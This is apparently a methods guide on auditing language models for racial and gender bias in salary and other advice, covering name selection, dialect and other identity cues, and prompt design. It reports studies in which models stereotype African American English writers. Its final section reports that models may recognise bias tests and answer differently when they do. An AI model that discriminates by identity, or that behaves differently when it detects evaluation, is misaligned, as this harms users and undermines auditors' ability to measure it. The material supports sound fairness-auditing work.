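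In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022), which used five surveys with 11,530 respondents, people on average assumed that someone with a Black name had less education, a lower income and a lower social class than someone with a White name. Assumptions about class also affect perceived race. In *What Race Is Lacey?* (Barlow and Lahey, 2018), student raters were four times as likely to call a White name Black when they thought the mother was uneducated.

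Stating the person's education is a common way to keep names from signaling class, but it only partly works. In one of the surveys by Crabtree and colleagues, 1,858 people read that a named person had a high-school diploma, a state university degree or an Ivy League degree. Respondents placed people with Black names in a lower class even when they had the Ivy League degree, though that degree narrowed the gap considerably. The salary prompt gives both users the same job history, but a model that links names to class as the respondents did could still respond as if the users had different family backgrounds.

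Another remedy is to match names on class, for example by comparing Jabari with a White name whose bearers have similarly educated mothers. This reduces the class difference between the names but weakens the racial cue. If the gap in answers depended only on recognition of the names' race, an audit using Black names from the top quarter of mothers' education would need about 2.4 times as many answers as one using names from the bottom quarter.

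Researchers disagree about whether to control for class at all. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola (2017) used public records about names to test the standard practice in an audit with many aliases. Crabtree and colleagues cite that work as evidence that class signals did not influence the people being tested, but they object that public records describe real economic conditions, which Americans often misperceive. They add that assumptions about class may be part of how racial discrimination happens, in which case controlling for class would remove some of the discrimination the audit was meant to measure.

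An auditor who wants to know what happens to users called Lakisha should keep the class signal that the name carries, but testing whether race alone changes the model's answers requires names with similar class ratings. A list that includes Black and White names from both ends of the class range can answer both questions, provided there are enough names of each kind.

Names also suggest age. Johfre, writing in *Sociological Science*, tested 228 American names and found that most strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to see older-sounding names as White than as Black. A model could therefore recommend a higher salary for an older-sounding name because it associates age with experience. Auditors can't fix this with birth records alone, because the ages people guessed poorly matched the real ones. At a minimum, both groups' names should come from the same period. The children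 in the Massachusetts records are now about 50, so their names are a poor fit for an accountant with five years' experience.

Hispanic and Asian names can signal nationality as well as race or ethnicity. In their 2021 surveys about 600 full names, Crabtree and colleagues found that respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to assume US citizenship for Hispanic names than for White names. Respondents were more likely to assume citizenship when an Asian surname followed an English first name. Using such combinations helps separate the effect of race from that of nationality but limits the audit to people with English first names. Stating in both prompts that the user is a US citizen avoids that restriction but makes a request for salary advice sound slightly odd.

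### Frequency and tokens

Two further confounds, name frequency and tokenization, matter much more for models than for people. A model learns more about names that appear often in its training text. It also processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common names are usually a single token, while rarer ones are split into two or more.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names against the tokenizers of 12 models, the programs that split text into tokens. Among 7,469 of the more common names, 47.2% of those associated with White people were a single token in at least one model, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. When they combined race and gender, the share ranged from 64.8% for White men's names to 12.1% for Black women's. Name frequency and length explained only part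 of the difference.

In an early experiment, *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tested the effects of race and token length separately. They gave a language model multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in which the person's name should not matter. For each of 686 names, they built a profile of how often wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent", misled the model. They then tested whether a simple rule could tell two groups of names apart by their profiles, which would be right about half the time if the model treated the groups alike. The rule was nearly always right, both for Black and White names of the same gender and token length and for names of the same race and gender but different token lengths. Both factors therefore affected the model's behaviour, though the test does not show which group fared worse or by how much. The clearest results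 came from BERT, an older and much smaller model than today's chatbots.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested newer models with 200 matched pairs of names, like Emily and Emilee, in which one name was a single token and the other took two or three. Both names in a pair had the same racial and gender associations and were similar in length and frequency. The researchers measured how much each name raised the probability of words such as "excellent" at an intermediate stage of the model's processing. On average, single-token names scored higher for competence in hiring and for trustworthiness in lending. The effect was large in Qwen, small in Llama and inconsistent in Ministral. By the output stage, the hiring effect had reversed. The number of tokens in a name affected the models' internal processing, but its effect on the advice a user would receive is hard to predict from this experiment.

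In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had five small open models choose which of two names best fitted a sentence, 300,000 times in all. All five tended to choose the more popular name. Race had a smaller effect, which changed direction between models, and the number of tokens in a name made no visible difference. The experiment probably understates the effect of race, because the names came from lists of the 500 most popular, where distinctively Black names are scarce. Even so, if an audit compared common White names with rare Black ones, a preference for familiar names could look like a racial gap.

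Using only single-token names would remove token differences, but it would exclude most distinctively Black names, especially women's. It is usually better to include single-token and multi-token names in both groups and check whether the gap between groups is similar for both kinds of name. As with class, removing the difference also changes what the audit measures, because it would miss cases where users get worse advice because of how the model splits their names. An and Rudinger argue that a system will stay unfair unless developers address both tokenization and the demographic associations of names, because names from disadvantaged groups are split more often.

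### Why one or two names per group are not enough

If an audit uses only Emily and Lakisha, it cannot separate the effect of the group from the effects of the individual names. Sending each prompt 10,000 times would estimate the gap between Emily and Lakisha very precisely, but it would not show whether the gap between Anne and Tanisha is the same.

The 2004 résumé experiment shows that a single pair of names can mislead. Callback rates ranged from 2.2% (Aisha) to 9.6% (Ebony) for its nine African-American women's names, and from 7.9% (Emily) to 13.1% (Carrie and Kristen) for its nine white women's names. A study that used only Emily and Ebony would have suggested that employers preferred Black applicants.

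Some of that variation is due to chance, because each name appeared on only about 200 résumés. If employers treated all nine African-American women's names alike, the names' callback rates would still have a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was about 2.6 points, which suggests that employers did treat some of the names differently. Callback rates for the white women's names varied no more than expected by chance.

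Names that signal the same race and gender can also have very different effects on a model's output. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, tested 60 first names in a model that ranks professional profiles for searches such as "Who is an experienced doctor?". Kong predicted each name's effect on the score from the average for other names of the same race and gender. For the part of the score that came from words like "who" and "is", this group average explained about 11% of the variation between names. For the part that came from words like "doctor", it predicted worse than the overall average did. Replacing a name with an invented string changed the total score about as much as replacing it with another name. Testing only two names in this model would therefore have revealed little about race, though the result may not apply to chatbots.

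A permutation test shows the minimum number of names an audit needs. The auditor reassigns the group labels among the names in every possible way and counts how often the gap between groups is at least as large as the real one. With two names per group there are six possible assignments, and the real one and its reverse always give gaps of the same size. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/6, or 0.33, no matter how many answers the auditor collects. With three names per group the minimum is 0.10, and with four it is 0.03. If the names are matched in pairs and the labels can only be swapped within a pair, it takes six pairs to get below 0.05. Methods that assume the names' effects are normally distributed can produce smaller p-values, but two names per group are too few to check that assumption.

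Four names per group is a bare minimum. The more the model's answers vary from name to name, the more names an audit needs, because that variation adds to the standard error.

### A procedure for selecting names

The auditor starts with a list of candidate first names several times longer than the final one. For the salary audit, these could be names that appear at least 1,000 times in the voter files and are much more common in one racial group than in the other. They should come from people whose age is plausible for someone with five years' experience. The auditor then chooses several surnames per group and assigns them to first names at random, so that the result does not depend on a single pair of surnames such as Walsh and Washington.

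The second step is to test the full names on people. *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas* gives a simple method. The researchers asked 100 Americans to guess race and gender from 31 names, and used 24 that at least 80% had guessed correctly. With 100 raters, an observed rate of 80% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%, so borderline names need more raters. The auditor should also ask about class, age and citizenship, preferably with different raters for each question so that thinking about race doesn't influence the other answers. Published ratings can replace some of this work.

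Auditors also need to test the names on the model they are auditing. Wei and colleagues gave three models true-or-false statements such as "Mr. Johnson is African American" and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". They kept only names that each model matched to the intended race. One model, Phi-2, identified "Mr. Bean" as White but not "Ms. Bean", so the test should use the exact form of each name that will appear in the audit. The instruction-tuned versions of the models refused to guess, so the researchers had to use the names they had selected with the untuned versions. Auditors can also count each name's tokens at this stage, but they have to repeat the count for every model with a different tokenizer.

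*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) instead used the 20 most distinctive names for each gender and ethnic group according to a text-embedding model, which represents words as lists of numbers. This gives strong cues but favours extreme names over typical ones. In the New York records, only 18.9% of Black children had a name that was more common among the children of Black mothers than among those of White mothers.

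Next, the auditor matches the remaining names between groups on perceived age, frequency and token count, and also on class if the question is about race alone. Exact matches will be rare, but the groups only need similar averages and wide overlap, so that the auditor can check whether the gap persists among the most similar names.

Finally, the auditor should write down the rules for excluding names before collecting any salary figures. The rules should set a minimum recognition rate and exclude names that are also ordinary words, such as Precious, Heaven and Unique, all of which were on Gaddis's list. They should also exclude celebrities' names, such as Michael Jackson, which random pairing of first and last names can easily produce. None of the tests used to choose names should involve salary advice, since dropping names with surprising salaries would let the auditor shape the result.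 After the audit, the auditor should publish the average for every name and recalculate the gap with each name left out in turn. If removing a single name makes the gap disappear, the audit has found an effect tied to that name and has not yet shown a difference between groups.

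## Signalling identity by dialect, direct statement or past conversation

Many people who ask a chatbot about pay never mention their name. Their dialect, a direct statement such as "I'm a Black woman", or earlier conversations may still signal their identity to the model. Auditors have used all three as cues. The choice of cue affects the size of the gap an audit finds, sometimes its direction, and the number of prompts needed to detect it.

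### The matched-guise method

Psychologists devised the matched-guise method around 1960 to measure attitudes towards languages and dialects. Listeners hear the same message in two dialects, often from one speaker fluent in both, and rate each voice for traits such as intelligence. Because the message is the same, a difference in the ratings reflects how listeners see the dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a housing study in which one person telephoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mainly White areas, calls in African American English or Chicano English led to far fewer appointments than calls in standard English.

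Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the method to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that many but not all Black Americans speak, and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into prompts such as "A person who says [text] tends to be" and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective *x* is its average log ratio over the *n* pairs:

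$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{African American English text } i)}{p(x \mid \text{standard English text } i)}$$

A score of 0.10 means that the adjective is typically about 11% more probable after the African American English version. The researchers also tested unmatched tweets, because people who write in different dialects tend to discuss different subjects. This test is more realistic but mixes the effects of dialect and content.

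They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named the person's race instead, they were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Training on human feedback seems to have changed only how the models responded when race was named. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the top adjectives for Black people averaged −0.22 in GPT-3, which did not have this training, and 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. For African American English, the averages were −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that was not significant.

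Dialect also affected simulated decisions. Across 84 occupations the average score was −0.046, so a typical job was about 4.5% less probable after African American English, and the drop was largest for prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These rates combine matched and unmatched tweets, and they come from only two hypothetical cases. They show that dialect can change a model's verdict, but the size of the effect could be very different in a case with real evidence.

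### Dialect in later models

Newer models still respond to dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* tested 19 of them, including GPT-5. On average, they judged the writer of a self-introduction hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. They also favoured Black names over White ones by 3.1 points, so an audit that used only names would have missed a large disadvantage. Both effects had the same direction in all 19 models. But the dialect result comes from only 15 pairs of introductions, each tested 50 times, so its size could change considerably with other texts.

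In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and less articulate. The gap grew when a model was given both versions together, so an audit that presents them separately may understate the bias of a tool that ranks applicants against one another.

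The bias also grew when the prompt named the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding that overt prejudice was weaker. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a person's race, not the dialect of a text. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) cites similar results for German, where naming a dialect produced stronger stereotypes than showing examples of it. In the paper's own tests, larger and newer models associated Straattaal, a Dutch urban variety, more strongly with people from migrant backgrounds.

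### Is machine-translated dialect good enough?

Few tweets resemble a request for salary advice, so auditors often write requests in standard English and have a model translate them into dialect. Models imitate African American English unreliably. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared model-written text with interviews and tweets by real speakers. The habitual "be", as in "he be working", appeared 44 times per 10,000 sentences in real tweets but only 4 times in Llama 3's imitations. Gemma 2 used "ain't" about three times as often as the people interviewed. The imitation interviews also added absent fathers, gangs and poverty. Telling the model to translate literally should prevent such additions, but the grammar can still be wrong.

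Poor translations into dialect probably make dialect effects look smaller. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) compared 1,216 reasoning problems that people rewrote in African American English with problems that had dialect features inserted automatically. Models lost more accuracy on the human rewrites.

A caricature of a dialect could have the opposite effect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) signalled African American English with a single instruction that began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". They placed it before 2,219 sentence openings for two models to complete, and refusals fell almost to zero. Every prompt in that condition contained the same line, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of that sentence.

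Asking speakers whether a translation sounds natural is a useful but incomplete check. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) used rule-based methods that speakers had rated 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Speakers rated the model-based converter in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) 7.97 out of 10 for realism. However, in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators judged a model's continuations of real tweets to sound more like something a Black American would say than the tweets themselves. A translation can therefore score well because it matches what raters expect.

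*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a safer method, starting from 17,479 real tweets. A model translated each tweet into standard English and then back into the original dialect. The original and the back-translation share a dialect, so if the audited model answers them differently, the translation may have changed the meaning. The researchers therefore also calculated results for only those tweets whose answer stayed the same and whose back-translation native speakers found natural. Gemma 3 gave the original and the standard English version the same sentiment label for 84.9% of all tweets and 86.6% of this smaller set, so faulty translation explains little of its inconsistency.

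For a salary audit, the best source of dialect prompts is several speakers of the dialect, who write the requests as they would type them to a chatbot. Many Black Americans switch between dialects, and some may choose standard English when typing to a chatbot. The auditor should record how often that happens, because the more common it is, the fewer users a dialect gap would affect.

### What to compare the dialect with

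A request in African American English usually looks less formal than its standard English translation, so a model that gives lower figures to everyone who writes casually would appear to penalise the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain their results, and concluded that neither explained them adequately.

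Abdullah and Orji separated identity from prestige by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Both suggest the same nationality and race, but only Nigerian Standard English has official prestige. All ten models associated Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than the American standard when the prompt concerned a prospective tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer, as with a roommate. Both prestige and identity therefore seem to matter. A model wrote the Nigerian versions, while the African American ones came from real tweets, so comparisons between the two are less reliable.

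An auditor can add a third version of each request in informal standard English, with contractions and slang but no features of African American English. Suppose the average recommendations are $90,000 for the standard version, $88,500 for the informal one and $87,500 for African American English. Informality then accounts for $1,500 of the $2,500 gap, and $1,000 is specific to the dialect. Speakers of the dialect face the whole gap, but a claim about race should rest on the $1,000. Detecting a $1,000 difference takes about six times as many requests as detecting the whole gap, if the answers are equally variable.

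Standard English is not a specifically White dialect, so comparing African American English with Standard English measures it against a default. A White regional dialect would be a poor substitute because it would introduce differences of region or class.

### Direct statements and past conversations

A direct statement avoids these problems, since "I'm Black" and "I'm White" differ by one word. But people rarely announce their race when asking for advice, and models may have learned to respond carefully to such labels. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave models 100 moral dilemmas and either stated the race and gender of the people involved or hid them in a logic puzzle. Decisions moved against the person concerned 4.4 percentage points more often with the puzzle than with the direct statement, and in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. The shift persisted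 when the researchers kept only correctly solved puzzles, although three of the 13 models they analysed moved the other way.

Stating identity directly does not always make models look fairer. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared names, statements and past conversations across seven models and 10.5 million answers. They found larger group differences with highly explicit cues. Haq and Saldías found that models refused more requests when users said they were Black. Auditors therefore cannot treat the bias measured with direct statements as an upper or lower limit on the bias they would measure with other cues.

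Past conversations are the most natural cue for a chatbot that remembers its users. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real chatbot conversations from 1,396 people who had described their own demographics, and placed each one before questions on health, law, politics, benefits and pay. Llama 3 and Qwen3 recommended lower salaries for non-White users than for White users, and higher salaries for women than for men.

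The conversations differ in topic and in the replies the users received, so these are not paired prompts in the strict sense. Because the independent unit is the person, placing one conversation before 100 questions produces 100 answers but data on only one user. For health and law, Kearney and colleagues selected the questions about which each model was most uncertain. This makes a gap easier to detect, but probably larger than it would be for typical questions.

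### Four cues in one audit

Tonneau and colleagues tested whether an audit's conclusion depends on which identity cue it uses. They drew 501 questions about health, salaries and legal rights from the collection by Kearney and colleagues and expanded them into 14,440 requests, each to be answered with yes, no or a dollar figure. Adding the cues to these requests produced 14.8 million prompts.

| Cue | How the model received it | Prompts |
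|---|---|---|
| Name | A stored note with one of 200 names from each of three lists | 8,664,000 |
| Past conversation | One of 200 real conversations from each of two collections | 5,776,000 |
| Direct statement | A stored note such as "User is a Black male", in 23 wordings | 332,120 |
| Dialect | The request itself, translated into African American English | 14,440 |

The dialect prompts make up only 0.1% of the total. GPT-5 nano translated 546 fragments, which the researchers combined into full requests. One native speaker checked every fragment and corrected two. With only one checker, the researchers cannot measure how often speakers would disagree. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the three speakers who rated back-translations were unanimous about naturalness only 79.6% of the time.

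The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on the three kinds of advice, for nine combinations of task and model. For each cue, they divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue gave a ratio above 1 and another gave a ratio below 1, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Cues also disagreed in this way in eight of the nine combinations when the researchers compared users by gender.

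The salary reversals are less dramatic than they appear from that count. Depending on the cue, GPT-5.2 recommended between 0.1% less and 1.8% more to Black users, Llama between 0.6% less and 1.5% more, and OLMo between 8% less and 0.6% more. If gaps below 1% are ignored, each model has gaps in only one direction, but the choice of cue would still determine whether an auditor found one. Legal advice from GPT-5.2 varied more widely, from 4.1% fewer favourable answers for Black users to 2.4% more.

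Tonneau and colleagues also compared each cue's conclusion with the majority conclusion for the same combination of task and model. For race, 23 of 71 single-cue conclusions (32.4%) disagreed with the majority, and for gender 22.6% did. They describe this as how often a single-cue audit would get the direction wrong. That is slightly too strong, because "no difference" was a possible conclusion and also counted as a disagreement. The majority also favours names, since three of the seven or eight cues in each combination were name lists that behaved almost identically. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations, and past conversations did in five.

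### Recognition and dilution

One reason for the disagreement is that models recognise some cues much more often than others. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
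| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Names from voter files | 11.2% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Names from perception ratings | 4.7% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Names from mortgage applications | 4.7% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Past conversations | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The names on each list help explain the differences. The voter-file list includes Jadarius and Lakendra, while the ratings-based list includes Jackson and Naomi. The rates also depend on what a model answers when unsure. When a prompt had no cue, Llama and OLMo nearly always answered White, whereas GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

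Low recognition can make an audit much more expensive. Suppose a cue changes the answer by an amount *D* when the model recognises the group, and has no effect otherwise. If the model recognises the group in a share *r* of prompts, then

$$\text{average effect} = r \times D, \qquad \text{required sample} \propto \frac{1}{r^2}$$

For GPT-5.2 and the voter-file names, *r* is 0.356, so the audit needs about eight times as many prompts (1/0.356²) as it would with perfect recognition. A $1,200 effect among recognised users becomes an average gap of $427, so the standard error has to fall from $429 to about $153. At the 9.7% recognition rate for dialect, the audit needs about 106 times as many prompts as it would with perfect recognition.

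Mistakes in the other group dilute the effect further. Llama recognised just under 5% of the Black names from the mortgage list but also labelled about 1.8% of the White names as Black. The effective share is the difference, about 3%, which raises the required sample by a further factor of about 2.5.

An auditor needs the larger sample, and the multiplier applies, when the goal is to detect a $1,200 effect among users whose race the model recognises. If the $1,200 threshold instead refers to the average gap between users with Black and White names, as in the salary audit, the target stays at $1,200 because dilution is part of what those users experience.

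The calculation also fails if a cue affects answers in some other way. OLMo never identified a writer of African American English as Black, so the formula predicts no effect from dialect. Yet dialect changed OLMo's answers more than any other model's, and lowered the salaries it recommended by 8%. OLMo may have responded to the wording itself, or inferred the writer's race without stating it when asked.

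Reading level is one measurable difference in wording. The translations into African American English scored 0.65 school grades lower on a standard readability formula, while past conversations raised the score by about five grades. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model. For OLMo, each grade was associated with $400 in salary, so 0.65 grades would explain only about $260, while an 8% gap on an $80,000 salary is $6,400. Most of the effect must come from something else, perhaps tone or vocabulary that the formula does not capture.

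Whether the model recognises the user's identity also appears to matter. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White, after adjusting for the cue, the reading level and the request. The cue itself added only $238. But nobody randomised the guesses, and the names that prompt a guess of "Black" may also suggest a different age or social class. Auditors should therefore report the recognition rate alongside the gap, but not divide the gap by that rate to estimate a "true" effect.

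### Separate results and the choice of cue

Pooling all four cues into one average would require fewer prompts, but the result depends on how the auditor weights the cues. Suppose a model recommends salaries 8% lower for users who write in African American English and shows no gap for the other three cues. Weighting the cues equally gives an average gap of 2%, which matches none of the four cues. Weighting them by the proportions of prompts that Tonneau and colleagues used would give a gap of less than $10 on a $120,000 salary.

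Pooling makes sense within one kind of cue, such as several phrasings of the same statement. It can also estimate the average gap across all users, provided the weights match how often people reveal their identity in each way. Otherwise the auditor should follow Tonneau and colleagues in reporting each cue separately, together with the range. Estimating the gap for four cues with equal precision takes about four times as many prompts as for one, before any correction for multiple tests. Detecting a $1,200 difference between two cues takes twice as many pairs per cue as detecting a $1,200 gap with one, because the difference between two independent estimates has √2 times the standard error of each.

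The best cue depends on how the deployed model will learn about people. Names suit chatbots that store them and tools that read résumés. Direct statements suit systems that read forms or medical records listing a patient's race. They are also the easiest way to test whether a model reacts to race at all, because recognition is nearly perfect in most models. Dialect suits tools that read people's own words, such as messages from prospective tenants, but testing it requires speakers of the dialect and an informal comparison text. Past conversations suit assistants with long-term memory. Auditors of these assistants should match conversations by topic and recruit as many people as possible. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 conversations per group from each collection, and Weeber and colleagues used only five per group, so millions of answers were based on very few users.

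The salary audit tests how the model treats users called Emily and Lakisha, so names remain its main cue. A smaller set of prompts that state the user's race would show whether the model responds to race when it doesn't have to infer it from a name. To make a claim about Black users in general, the auditor would also need a dialect comparison with its own full sample.

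## Building matched prompts and choosing the answer format

After choosing the names, the auditor of salary advice has to write the prompts that will contain them. Which prompts the auditor compares and what form of answer the auditor requests can change the result as much as the names do.

### Matched pairs or single applications

Researchers who send fictitious résumés disagree about how many each employer should receive. A matched pair sent to the same job cancels out everything about that job. If the two outcomes in a pair have a correlation of *ρ*, pairing reduces the standard error to

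$$SE_{\text{matched}} = \sqrt{1-\rho} \times SE_{\text{unmatched}}$$

An unmatched study needs 1/(1 − *ρ*) times as many applications as a matched one for the same precision. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, that factor was about three, which implies a correlation *ρ* of about 0.67.

The drawback is that several similar applications may make an employer suspicious. Balfe, Button and colleagues (2021), in *Infrequent Identity Signals and Detection Risks in Audit Correspondence Studies*, found that this shrinks the measured gap. They sent each of 118 American mortgage lenders four e-mails, a week apart, asking for help with a loan. Two of the four were from same-sex couples. Over the four weeks, lenders replied to same-sex couples 11 percentage points less often than to other couples. In the first two weeks, leaving out any second request from a same-sex couple, the gap was 27 points.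 By the fourth week, lenders were replying more often to same-sex couples. With so few lenders, the sizes of these gaps are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with some lenders having guessed that they were being tested.

Employers who suspect nothing may still compare applications with each other. If a job receives two applications with Black names and two with White names, each Black-named applicant competes with two White-named applicants, while each White-named applicant competes with only one. Phillips (2017), in *Do Comparisons of Fictional Applicants Measure Discrimination When Search Externalities Are Present?*, pooled seven experiments and found that improving one application also helped the others sent to the same job, by 31% as much as it helped the improved one. If White names help the other applicants in the same way, matched designs understate discrimination. Phillips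 estimated that correcting for this would raise the measured racial gap by 19% on average, though the figure depends on assumptions that are hard to test. He recommends sending one application per job or assigning the names independently.

Neither problem arises with a model that receives each prompt in a fresh conversation. Matching is also likely to improve precision more than it does in audits of employers, because the job determines most of the recommended salary. If the correlation between matched answers is 0.95, an unmatched audit would need 20 times as many prompts. Auditors therefore have little reason to use an unmatched design, provided they switch off any memory that carries over between conversations. Both problems return when a single prompt describes several people.

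### Crossing scenarios with names

In a fully crossed design, every scenario appears with every name. For example, 12 job offers and 16 names make 192 prompts. Both groups receive the same offers, so differences between jobs cancel out. The auditor can also calculate the gap between groups for each offer and the average for each name.

Assigning offers to names at random is riskier, because small imbalances matter when jobs differ much more than groups do. Suppose one offer is worth $60,000 more than another, and random assignment pairs the better offer with 55% of the White names and 45% of the Black names. The audit would show a $6,000 gap even if the model had no bias, five times the $1,200 threshold.

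If crossing details such as surnames or cities would require too many prompts, the auditor can rotate them across prompts instead, as long as each appears equally often with each group. If the model refuses to answer for one name, or gives a range instead of a figure, dropping only that answer unbalances the crossed design by leaving the groups with different sets of jobs. The auditor should drop the matching answer too, and report how often each group's prompts failed.

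### Rating, deciding and ranking

Auditors have asked models to rate one person at a time, to accept or reject each person, and to rank several people side by side. These formats do not always give the same results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred women when choosing among job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when considering one candidate at a time.

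To isolate the effect of the answer format, Lukk varied how 14 models were asked to judge the same kinds of requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. He wrote 75 templates by hand to keep models' biases out of the materials, and modelled them on 1.3 million real crowdfunding campaigns. Combining each template with four racial groups and two genders gave 600 requests.

When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, they favoured minority names slightly, by 0.09 points for Black, 0.06 for Hispanic and 0.05 for Asian names. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian names 0.067 positions behind White ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.017 to 0.116. Hispanic names came 0.044 positions behind, with an interval that just included zero, and Black names showed no detectable gap.

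The reversal is therefore clear for only one group, and even for that group the rating advantage could be as small as 0.005 points. The reversal is also small in practical terms. Swapping two neighbours in one list out of 30 would produce a gap of 0.067 positions.

Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications from each field, paired each one with all 40 names Lukk had used, and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Their main test, which they chose before collecting any data, was whether the gap between Black and White names in hiring changed direction between rating and ranking. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of their 36 planned comparisons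 between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

The table compares the Black–White gaps in the two studies, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive figures favour Black names.

| Answer format | Lukk: charitable aid, 14 models | Vohra and Ravikiran: hiring, 5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.09 points (0.05 to 0.14) | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) |
| Yes or no | Not tested | −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to 0.2) |
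| Ranking | No detectable gap | +0.008 positions (−0.044 to 0.060) |

Both sets of rating results suggest a small advantage for Black names. The ranking results are harder to compare because Lukk required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. Part of the reversal may therefore come from forcing models to choose between equal candidates. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's materials on their own five models, both effects were in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero. For hiring, their equivalence tests ruled out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, but they did not rule one out for lending or triage.

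Ranking also produces less evidence than the same number of independent answers would. If one of four candidates moves up, another has to move down, so the four positions are a single observation of how the model ordered that list. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore treated each list as a unit when they calculated the standard errors of their enlarged hiring sample.

The best format is usually the one the deployed product uses. People who want salary advice ask about themselves, so the salary audit should present one person at a time. An audit of a tool that shortlists applicants needs side-by-side prompts, since Kondapally and colleagues found that direct comparison increased dialect bias. A product used in both ways needs both audits, even if the first gives a good result.

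### When the model recognises the test

Side-by-side prompts bring back the risk that models will detect the test. In another experiment, Lukk asked the models to divide $10,000 among several requests. The typical model divided the money equally every time when four requests were identical except for names signalling different races, but only 2% of the time when the requests also described different circumstances. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the gender gap from $25 to $102.

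Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the first kind of prompt as a test of bias and given the socially acceptable answer. That answer may also have been right, since identical needs deserve identical help. He considers the behaviour specific to protected attributes, because the models rarely split the money equally when otherwise identical requests gave different causes for the person's hardship. But the cause of hardship could reasonably affect the decision, so that comparison doesn't prove his claim.

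As a better control, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four copies of one application that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models ranked all four as equal every time, just as they did when the copies differed only in racially distinctive names. The equal rankings are therefore not specific to race, and they are weak evidence of how the models would treat applicants who differ in other ways.

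The researchers also showed each model its own earlier prompt in a new conversation and asked what the prompt was for. The answers depended heavily on the wording of the question.

| Prompt | Called a fairness test when choosing from a list | Called a fairness test in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
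| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 74% | 5% |

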